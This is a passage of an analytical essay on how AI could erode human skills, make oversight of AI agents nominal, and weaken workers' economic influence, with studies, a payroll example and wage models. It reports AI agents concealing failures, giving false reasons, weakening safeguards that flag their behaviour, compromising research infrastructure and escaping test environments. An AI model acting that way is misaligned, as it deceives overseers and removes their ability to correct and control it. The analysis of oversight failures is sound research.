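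Adults learning on the job seem to run the same risk as students. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

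The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and the score gap appeared at every level of experience. Participants also knew a quiz was coming. Programmers at work usually don't have one to prepare for, so they might learn even less.

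The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing faults in code. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves. Four participants who let the assistant write everything finished fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others had it write the code, then asked it questions about that code, and averaged 86%. Two people who chose the method themselves are weak evidence, though the finding would be very useful if it held up.

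Newer coding agents, which edit a program directly, leave even less for the user to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. Half, chosen at random, used an agent, and the rest used a chatbot that offered only generic snippets of up to five lines. The agent's users built better games, but their understanding of their own code was more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. When both groups then had to extend their games with only the limited chatbot, the agent's users did slightly better because they started from more complete code. They did worse after adjustment for that head start, but most of them preferred the agent.

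Understanding one program is different from having a general skill, and every student in this experiment had some AI help. But the agent does seem to remove chances to learn. Surveys of working developers from November 2026 only partly fit this. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of respondents named skill degradation as a problem. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that with AI they read less documentation, and stepped through code and discussed problems with colleagues less often. But they also said they fixed bugs and solved hard problems alone about as much as without AI. These are developers' impressions of their own work, which may be wrong in either direction.

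*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) links incomplete checking to a loss of understanding, and argues that seniority doesn't reliably make developers good at working with AI. It also found a partial remedy in shared team conventions, which can help developers understand code they didn't write.

### Do experienced doctors lose their skills?

The best-known evidence that experts lose a skill after working with AI comes from four Polish clinics. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

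The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

This before-and-after comparison wasn't randomised, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, objects that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and tired doctors may have found less. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same. These matter most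 for cancer, but they were rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate change.

A Norwegian trial from June 2026 found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise wasn't significant after adjusting for differences between patients. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same, which looks a lot like chance.

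The Norwegian trial was large enough to detect a loss as big as the Polish one. In Poland the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 31% after adjustment, whereas the Norwegian results are compatible with anything from an 18% fall to an 11% rise in the odds of finding a polyp. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may fade once the AI is gone. The measures also differed. The Norwegian trial didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a decline in doctors' ability to spot only those.

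Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI held steady. Over three years, doctors may improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the Polish result as a "signal", its term for findings from a single study or a weak design. Given the Norwegian trial as well, a temporary lapse in attention seems more likely than a lasting loss of skill, at least over the few years studied so far.

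### When a lost skill costs people power

Even if the Polish result is right, a clinic that used AI every day might still find more adenomas than it did before adopting AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite an average gain of 8.1 percentage points from AI across 20 randomised trials, more than the six points their doctors lost when working without it. The loss would matter if the system failed or got worse, as in the invented hospital.

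Forgetting how to navigate by the stars does little harm, mainly because people can still judge whether satellite positions are right. If the Global Positioning System (GPS) shows a ship on dry land, its officer can see the error and use radar and charts instead. She also still chooses the port. But if a system plans the whole voyage, weighing fuel, weather and insurance, and she can no longer tell a good plan from a bad one, she may still have the right to reject a plan but has no basis for doing so. The skills worth keeping are those that let her judge the machine's output and act on that judgment.

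Shen and Tamkin make a similar distinction in programming. They left questions about writing code out of their quiz because anyone can fix a syntax error with a quick search. They kept questions on debugging, code reading and concepts because people need those skills to supervise AI-written code. The widest gap was in debugging, which is worrying, though they hadn't planned that comparison in advance. Supervisors who lack these skills may approve work without being able to find its errors.

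People may also need to learn a task before they can judge it. Liu and colleagues point out that a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even though calculators add fractions perfectly well. But plenty of people can judge work they couldn't do themselves when the results are quick and visible. A patient can't replace a hip, but she knows whether she can walk afterwards. A missed adenoma may cause no symptoms for years, so somebody has to be able to judge the examination itself.

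*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) makes the stronger claim that people could lose their autonomy even to an AI that always acted in their interests. If it made better choices than they did about work, money and partners, deciding for themselves would come to seem irrational, and they would lose the ability through disuse. Krook compares this to conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian for someone who can't manage their own affairs. The argument assumes that nothing could compensate for lost autonomy, which many people would dispute. It also treats all decisions alike, although the ship's officer gives up far more by letting a machine decide where she should go than by letting it work out where she is. Krook's scenario requires people to let AI choose their goals, and none of the experiments on fractions, code or colonoscopy tested that.

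### From one person to a whole profession

Most people can't service their own brakes, but this doesn't disempower them because mechanics can do it for them. When one person loses a skill, it does little harm to society as long as enough others keep it, but it becomes a problem for everyone if too few people still have it.

The loss of skills would probably start in junior jobs. Trainees have traditionally covered the cost of their training by doing simple work, much of which AI can now do. A firm that trains juniors anyway bears that cost and may then lose them to a competitor that trained nobody. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* reports that companies are already hiring fewer juniors, but hiring also falls for other reasons, such as a weak economy.

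Employers may also find it harder to see who is learning. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students who knew more about web programming built better games with the limited chatbot. With the agent, everyone built a good game, and prior knowledge made no clear difference to its quality, though it still made a large difference to how well students understood the code. A manager who looked only at the finished work couldn't have told which trainees would be able to check an AI's code in ten years.

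A shortage would also take years to appear. Suppose a country has 1,000 senior radiologists, and each year 40 retire and 40 trainees qualify after eight years of training. Hospitals then halve the number of training posts. The number of senior radiologists stays at 1,000 for eight years, because the trainees already in the system keep qualifying. After that it falls by 20 a year. If hospitals restored the posts five years into the decline, the additional trainees would take another eight years to qualify, and by then the country would have 740 senior radiologists.

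People might stop learning a skill even before the jobs that use it disappear, because they expect AI to take over the work. This is called anticipatory disinvestment. For example, a student might consider a course that would cost $100,000 in fees and lost wages and raise her pay by $10,000 a year for 30 years. Ignoring interest, she would earn an extra $300,000. If she expects AI to wipe out the extra pay three years after she qualifies, she would earn only an extra $30,000, which is less than the course costs, so it would be sensible for her to do something else.

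A student's decision about whether to learn a skill depends on what she expects AI to do, so a mistaken forecast could deter her as easily as a correct one. Employers who then couldn't find enough qualified people might buy AI instead, which would make the forecast look right. Even if the forecast were correct, society might still benefit from having some people who could tell when AI was wrong. The student has no reason to consider that benefit, because nobody is offering to pay her for it.

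A shortage of skilled people should work against this by pushing up pay and attracting new students. How well this works depends on whether pay rises before the people who could teach those students have retired. So far, anticipatory disinvestment is a prediction based on incentives, without good data to support it. Researchers could test it by checking whether applications to the fields that students expect AI to take over fall before the number of jobs in those fields does.

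## How human oversight inside organisations becomes nominal

An organisation can lose control of its AI systems even if its staff keep their skills. Reviewers who know what an error looks like can still miss it if they see only part of the work or have two minutes to read it, or catch it too late if they see the work only after it has taken effect. Their oversight becomes nominal when they still sign off decisions but have no real chance of changing them.

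### Four stages of handing over decisions

Suppose a company runs payroll for thousands of small employers. Its programmers often have to change the software, for instance when a tax rule changes. The company brings in AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by themselves.

In the first stage, AI drafts and a person decides. A programmer reads a new tax rule, asks the AI for code to implement it, and chooses whether to use it. She keeps her full authority, but she sees one solution instead of working through several. If the draft treats a bonus as ordinary pay, she may never consider that the law might treat it differently.

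In the second stage, AI decides and a person approves. An agent reads the tax rule, writes the code, tests it and asks for permission to install it. Because the programmer hasn't read the rule herself, she can check whether the code matches the agent's summary, but not whether the summary is correct. Her only remaining power is to reject the code, which is awkward because she would have to explain to colleagues why work that passed its tests should wait, whereas approving it takes one click.

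In the third stage, changes take effect immediately and a person reviews a sample. Suppose the agents make 1,000 changes a day and people read 50 of them. The reviewers get a fair picture of the usual quality but rarely see an unusual fault. If one change in 5,000 is seriously wrong, the agents make such a change about every five days, and the reviewers come across one about every 100 days. By the time they see it, the faulty code has already been calculating people's wages, so they can only repair the damage.

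In the last stage, a person finds out what the agents did only afterwards. A manager receives a weekly summary of how many changes the agents made and how many failed their tests. He could order the agents to stop, but the summary comes from the system he is supposed to oversee, and he no longer knows enough about the work to tell what the summary leaves out.

Even the last stage can be sensible for work where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, such as the layout of a payslip. Problems arise if the company moves its tax calculations through the stages as quickly as its payslip layouts. An earlier stage isn't always safer, because someone who approves every change in a hurry may catch fewer errors than someone who reads a small sample properly.

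### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before AI agents existed. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators monitored automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. Designers often saw operators as unreliable, so they automated everything they could. Operators lost the routine work that had kept them in practice and were left with the tasks designers couldn't work out how to automate, which tended to be the hardest.

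Operators also usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but one who is out of practice overshoots and then can't tell whether the strange readings come from the fault or from their own corrections.

Even a highly skilled operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been watching and must suddenly act has no such preparation. The payroll programmer would be in the same position if she were woken at night to repair a fault in code she had never read.

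Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers could make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until nobody can bring it under control.

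Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the operator has an "impossible task" in checking the computer's decisions. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, then asks a person to make sure it makes them well. The person can't follow each decision in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If human judgment wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it may not be good enough to spot the bad ones either.

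A loss of operating skill could remain hidden for a generation. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later supervisors wouldn't have those skills. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues returned to the subject in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (2012) and noted that society had become highly dependent on complex technological systems.

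Some of this applies less to office work, because a payroll company can often hold a change back until the next day, while a plant operator has to respond as the chemical reaction continues. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. The payroll company's reviewers could therefore do much better than her plant operators, as long as the company gives them enough time.

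### What changes with AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents make Bainbridge's problem worse. Its central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". The person using an agent usually has to supervise it as well, so the person who is supposed to stop it also wants the task finished. The agent repeatedly asks for permission, and after enough harmless requests people stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue.

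Agents also produce plans, written reasoning, instructions to software tools and messages to other agents faster than even a careful supervisor can review them, so people take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts can fail, because agents sometimes conceal failures or give reasons that didn't drive their actions. The developers also became unfamiliar with the code, which made even simple faults hard to find and fix.

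Mitchell and colleagues' claim covers problems that last for different lengths of time. A tired reviewer recovers with rest, and an overloaded one recovers when there is less to read. A programmer who has lost track of the code might need days to catch up. A lost skill could take years to rebuild, but the evidence for skill loss is the weakest. Mitchell and colleagues cite self-reported mental decline and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither measures how well anyone supervises an agent, and the Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no clear loss of skill among doctors after a period of using AI. Fatigue and overload could still make oversight nominal even if nobody lost a skill.

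Poor oversight could also affect how later agents behave. A tired reviewer tends to approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. If developers count approvals as successes and train on them, the next agent may produce more plans of that kind, which reviewers will approve even faster. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a risk, not something they observed. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model and found no strong leaning towards disempowering answers, which suggests that this outcome isn't inevitable.

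Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people a page to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That difference is real, though people may still learn which actions deserve their attention. They partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and records will solve the problem, but point out that explanations can also increase misplaced trust. They think organisations also need measures such as enforced breaks and planted test errors.

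Others expect better-aligned agents to make supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. If agents did become far more reliable, the remaining errors would be rarer. Bainbridge noted that people can't keep their attention on something for more than about half an hour when very little happens, which suggests they would be even worse at noticing those errors.

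### A thousand changes a day

The payroll company's oversight becomes nominal if its reviewers have too little time to check each change. If a careful review takes ten minutes, 1,000 changes a day require about 167 hours of work. That would occupy about 21 people working eight-hour days without breaks or meetings. If the company has only four reviewers, they have less than two minutes per change.

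Four reviewers could spend that time on two-minute reviews or on fewer ten-minute reviews. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 changes are harmful, and a reviewer catches 80% of the harmful changes they review for ten minutes but only 20% of those they review for two.

| Reviewers | What they read | Harmful changes caught per day |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | Every change, for ten minutes | 8 |
| 4 | Every change, for just under two minutes | 2 |
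| 4 | 192 changes chosen at random, for ten minutes | 1.5 |
| 4 | The 192 changes that a filter rates riskiest, for ten minutes | 5.6 |

The last row assumes that the filter picks out seven of the ten harmful changes. Four people with a good filter would then do more than two-thirds as well as 21 people without one. The company's records would look the same in the first two rows, with 1,000 approvals a day and a reviewer's name beside each, so an auditor who counted approvals couldn't tell whether the reviews were careful.

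*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this problem for coding agents, treating human attention as limited. Each action sent to a person for approval uses up some attention and makes the person more likely to approve the next one without reading it. Sending more actions for review can therefore make the system less safe, and the safest policy in the model sends only some of them. This result comes from a model, not from observing reviewers, and the right number for a real team would depend on how quickly its members tire.

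In the example, filtering stops three of the ten harmful changes from reaching a person, and it makes the reviewers depend on the filter as well as on the agents. If the filter is software that the agents can edit, they may weaken it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

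### How much work still goes through people

AI companies use agents heavily themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the company's agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the agents didn't necessarily improve by that much.

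Agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for running finished models. Bainbridge thought monitoring was the job people did worst, so handing it to agents might improve oversight. None of these figures measure whether anyone checked the finished work, which matters most for oversight.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found that AI had automated some parts of AI research but that humans remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's, because Google counted code changes and OpenAI counted research tasks of a certain length. It also doesn't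 measure how well people understood the changes, since a person might steer one by rewriting half of it or by typing one sentence.

Outside the AI industry, the best evidence is an April 2026 report by a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which studied more than 20 companies in four industry groups. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), workers in the AI applications the group examined spent more time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand. Bainbridge would have expected that shift, but the group found no consistent pattern in how the applications changed the skills jobs required, so its report doesn't support a general claim that supervisors are becoming less skilled.

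### Competitive pressure and its limits

The payroll company's managers may know that two minutes is too short to review a change and still not hire anyone. Reading every change properly would take 17 more reviewers, or $2.55 million a year if each costs $150,000. The new reviewers would stop six more harmful changes a day, or 1,500 over 250 working days. Hiring them therefore pays for itself only if the average harmful change costs the company more than $1,700.

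Competition can reduce human oversight even if no manager wants less of it. If a company saves money by employing fewer people to review AI decisions, it can charge lower prices, and a more careful rival loses customers until it cuts its review too. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of pressure across the economy, because companies that delegate effectively to AI could gain an advantage over their rivals.

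AI developers seem to feel the same pressure. EconoTimes reports that, in answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. The researchers didn't have to act on their answers, but the result suggests that a laboratory without agents would expect to fall well behind. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI that helps build its successors as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. He may have addressed the whole industry because a company that slowed down alone would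 risk losing ground.

Liability can make careful review worthwhile for the payroll company. Suppose a harmful change does $5,000 of damage, mostly to employees who receive the wrong pay, and the company bears only $1,000 of it. Careful review would then cost the company more than it saves, even though it costs less than the total damage it prevents. If the law made the company pay the full $5,000, hiring the reviewers would save it money. Plaintiffs can also ask courts to order changes. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments, and asked for a court order requiring safeguards.

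Companies also slow down after errors that harm them. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Some training soon resumed under tighter security, but reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release stayed paused for two weeks. OpenAI's measured research effort on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly in response to a July security incident. Errors are most likely to slow a company down when they are sudden and obvious. A payroll fault that makes pension contributions slightly too low might go unnoticed for years, and by then the company could have won many customers with its lower prices.

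Customers can also insist on human review. Bainbridge expected automated systems to keep a substantial human role, partly because the public wouldn't accept high-risk systems without one. But customers usually can't see how long each review takes. The payroll company could truthfully promise that a person approves every change, even with four reviewers who have two minutes each. To guard against nominal review, customers would have to ask how much work reviewers have and how many errors they catch.

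### When a company can't switch the system off

After a few years, the payroll company may, like the invented hospital, have the right to switch its AI off but no practical way to do it. Its agents make 1,000 changes a day. If a programmer can make five, matching them would take 200 programmers, and the company has perhaps a dozen. No employee has read all of the code. The records list each change but not the agent's reason for it, and the last version people wrote lacks three years of tax rules.

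How serious this is depends on how long the company can last without the agents and how long it would take to rebuild its own ability to do the work. If the current software can run unchanged for two months and the company can hire enough programmers in one, it can still switch the agents off, though at some expense. It can't switch them off if a new tax rule takes effect next week and rebuilding would take a year. The company could test how much it depends on the agents by pausing them for a week in a quiet month and recording which tasks its staff couldn't finish.

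Bainbridge drew a similar distinction between processes that people can shut down and those that they must keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. OpenAI's shutdown in July was of the first kind. It shows that a company can stop an important AI system and restart it later, but model training can wait for two weeks, and OpenAI didn't have to do the work by hand in the meantime. A payroll company that stopped its system would have to, because employees still expect to be paid on time.

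The payroll company's customers may be less trapped than the company itself. If it failed, employers could move to a competitor that still had programmers who understood its own software. They would lose that option if competition had pushed every payroll company to cut those programmers.

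## How people could lose economic influence

If a company treats people badly, its customers can take their money elsewhere and its workers can quit. AI that could do most jobs would weaken both kinds of influence. Companies would need fewer workers, and people who live on wages would account for a smaller share of total spending, even if their pay rose.

### Wages, spending and the power to refuse

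A strike gives workers influence because production stops without them. If the payroll programmers walked out the week before a tax change, the company would have to bargain. More often, people refuse by not applying for a job. Kulveit and colleagues note that job seekers prefer some industries to others, so a company that does something most people consider harmful may have to pay more or accept weaker staff. A company that could run on AI workers would avoid both problems.

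Spending also influences what companies produce, but a person's influence depends on how much they can spend compared with other buyers. If incomes in one town doubled while incomes everywhere else rose twentyfold, the town's residents could buy more than before, but few companies would design products with them in mind.

Companies might prefer AI even where a person could do the job equally well. They can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computers it runs on, whereas each new accountant takes years to train. Kulveit and colleagues add that employing people means paying minimum wages and social security contributions and following safety rules, while AI systems have few equivalent costs.

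When earlier machines replaced workers, new jobs appeared. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) argues that this might not happen again, because new jobs only recombine small tasks that people already did in old ones. For example, the new job of writing chatbot prompts consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging it. AI that could do every such task could also do the new jobs. The argument is much weaker if there are even a few tasks that AI can't do, because people could then move into work that depends on them.

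### How pay can rise while influence falls

A simple model separates the two. Suppose an economy makes everything with labour *L* and AI capital *M*, meaning the computers, robots and software that can do work. Its output is

$$Y = \left(aM^r + (1-a)L^r\right)^{1/r}$$

where *a* is the weight of AI in production and *r* describes how easily AI can replace labour. If competition pays each input what its last unit adds to output, the labour share is

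$$s = \frac{(1-a)L^r}{aM^r + (1-a)L^r}$$

and the wage is *sY/L*. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, use the same formula for the labour share. Economists usually describe ease of replacement by the elasticity of substitution, which here is 1/(1 − *r*). At *r* = 0.5 the elasticity is 2, so if wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of AI, companies use 2% more AI per worker.

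If *a* = 0.4, *r* = 0.5 and *L* = 1, raising *M* from 1 to 100 cuts the labour share from 60% to 13% but lifts the wage from 0.60 to 2.76. Workers can buy 4.6 times as much, while output is 21 times larger. These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. The same model can also be used to estimate how much harm a strike would do.

| Case | Labour share | Wage | Output lost if half the workers stop |
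|---|---|---|---|
| Start, *M* = 1 | 60% | 0.60 | 30% to 38%, depending on *r* |
| *M* = 100, AI and labour need each other (*r* = −1) | 99% | 1.64 | 50% |
| *M* = 100, AI replaces labour fairly easily (*r* = 0.5) | 13% | 2.76 | 7% |
| *M* = 100, AI replaces labour perfectly (*r* = 1) | 1.5% | 0.60 | 0.7% |

Wages are highest at *r* = 0.5, but a strike at that point does far less damage than one at the start, so workers are relatively disempowered despite their higher pay. If AI and labour are each productive only with the other, more AI makes workers both richer and harder to do without.

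Relative losses can also turn into absolute ones. Suppose workers initially spend 20% of their pay on rent, and rents then rise in step with output because land in the city is limited. By *M* = 100, the same home would take 92% of a much larger wage. That figure is extreme, since builders would presumably respond to such prices, but people whose pay rises can still be outbid by buyers whose incomes have risen faster.

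### When wages fall as well

In every case with plentiful AI except the first, the labour share falls simply because so much AI is available to replace labour. Wages fall only under further conditions, and economists disagree about how likely those conditions are.

A fixed third input is one such condition. Suppose AI replaces labour perfectly, and both need land, which nobody can make more of. If land earns 40% of income and its quantity is set to 1, output is $(M+L)^{0.6}$ and the wage is

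$$w = 0.6\,(M+L)^{-0.4}$$

With one unit of labour, the wage falls from 0.60 to 0.24 as *M* rises from 0 to 9. Output nearly quadruples, but workers now share the land with nine times as many machines as there are workers, and their share of income drops from 60% to 6%. This is also only an illustration, and 40% is a high share of income for land. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, estimates that around 5% of world income goes to natural resources. With that figure, the same increase in machines would cut wages by 11%.

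Korinek and Suh also consider the speed of automation. They rank the small tasks that make up human work by how much computing each would take, and assume that machines take over the least demanding first. As long as people are scarce compared with machines, they do only what machines can't, and a unit of labour earns more than a unit of capital. When too few such tasks remain, some people have to do work that machines can also do, and a unit of labour earns only as much as a unit of capital. Saving counteracts this by adding machines, which makes people relatively scarce again. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation advances compared with how fast new capital is built.

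They simulated four versions of that race. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can perform every task people can.

| Scenario | Tasks automated | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in step with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
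| Aggressive AGI | All within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many at once, but a long tail stays human | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With the values Korinek and Suh chose, wages in both AGI scenarios end at just over a third of their starting level, even though the economy eventually grows by 18% a year. In another of their examples, with ten units of capital per worker, wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards drop by about 85%. So even decades of rising wages wouldn't rule out a sudden fall. They also find that wages could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests.

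*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes how workers could lose economic influence even if their total wages don't fall. In its model, AGI can do all work but computing power remains scarce, so a worker is paid what the computing power needed to do her work would cost. Workers' share of income shrinks because computing power keeps growing while the number of people doesn't. Once computers could do 99 times as much work as all people together, workers would receive at most 1% of income. Total wages would still be no lower than before AGI, because workers could otherwise set up a zone without AI and earn what they used to. This no longer holds if the zone has to compete with AI for land or energy.

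The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Restrepo compares wages under AGI with those in an economy that has no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's model too, workers without any machines earn the same as workers after full automation. Between those two points, workers gain and then lose the extra pay that comes from being scarce in a world full of machines, which is a large part of what people in rich countries earn now. Restrepo also expects the threat to stop working to lose its force. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today, but that in the AGI world, "we would not be missed".

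Average pay can also rise while many people's pay falls. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, divide workers by their relation to AI. Customer service staff and routine programmers compete with it directly, so their wages fall as it improves, even though the economy grows. Pay for doctors and teachers grows as fast as the economy, and pay for the engineers who build AI grows faster. If one company controlled AI and charged more for it, wages would fall less for the people AI replaces, but there would also be less new wealth to compensate them with.

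Other economists expect most wages to rise. Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share in the US and eleven other industrialised countries is above the level that would maximise wages, so further automation should raise average pay. They attribute about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) finds that AI raises wages unless it can replace labour far more easily than standard estimates suggest. Trammell accepts that capital and labour have complemented each other until now, citing a review of 2,419 estimates, but expects advanced AI and robots to change that. If he is right, estimates based on past machines are a poor guide to how AI will affect wages.

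### What the job market shows so far

The US labour share began falling well before chatbots were available to companies. Autor and Kausik put it at 67.8% in 1987 and 58.4% in 2019, which casts doubt on the century of stability that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Economists have attributed the decline to technology, foreign competition, weaker unions, an ageing population and the growing market power of large companies.

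The US labour share fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It fell again to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports, from Commerce Department data, that pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income. These series count different things, so the difference between their figures doesn't show a change in workers' share.

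Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.4%, while hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation. The model produces this combination of rising pay and a falling labor share at *r* = 0.5. The same pattern might also appear if large companies were using their market power to keep more of the gains. Autor and Kausik warn that their reassuring result wouldn't hold in that case, and that a falling labor share would then lower wages directly.

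US layoffs show little sign of an AI effect. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1% of payrolls. New claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week in early November, which Goldman Sachs called the lowest on record. Hiring is weaker. Employers hired 5.4 million people in September, a rate of 3.4%, and payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, although forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000.

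Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Lichtenberg reports. That is about 5,000 a month, equal to roughly 0.3% of the layoffs in September. The count leaves out companies that froze hiring or didn't replace people who left, so it could be much too low. It could also be too high, since blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting to weak sales. The monthly numbers also vary widely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May and 1,265 in October.

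As of June, Goldman estimated from its own model that AI was eliminating a net 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries. The bank also estimates that construction jobs linked to data centres are 319,000 above their normal trend. That figure isn't comparable with the 208,000 layoffs, because it estimates extra jobs while the layoff figure counts announcements. The construction work also ends when the data centres are finished.

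The evidence that AI is reducing employment is stronger for young workers in a few fields. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a Stanford study from August found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than expected. Goldman said that month that the effects were limited to "a narrow set of industries and workers". By late October, one of its memos described them as spreading to finance, telecoms and administrative services, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). Across industries, heavier AI use is associated with weaker job growth, but that correlation can't show which caused which.

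Goldman expects the larger effects to come later. Its economists point out that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell during each of four recessions and never recovered. They estimate that AI could displace up to 9% of workers. If they are right, low layoffs in a healthy economy are weak evidence of how many workers AI will eventually displace. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that AI will wipe out white-collar work. He expects the core tasks of a job to shrink while the checking and supervision around them grow. People might then lose influence while still counting as employed, like a payroll reviewer who approves a change every two minutes.

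None of these statistics measures bargaining power directly. The low hiring rate may be the most relevant, since a worker's threat to leave is more credible when other employers are hiring. But current data can't show whether the low rate is a temporary lull or the start of a lasting loss of bargaining power.

### Living off shares and transfers

Workers could also receive income from owning AI. In the illustration with *r* = 0.5, the income of AI's owners rises from 0.4 to 18.4. If workers owned 54% of the AI, they would still get 60% of all income, and that income would be 21 times larger.

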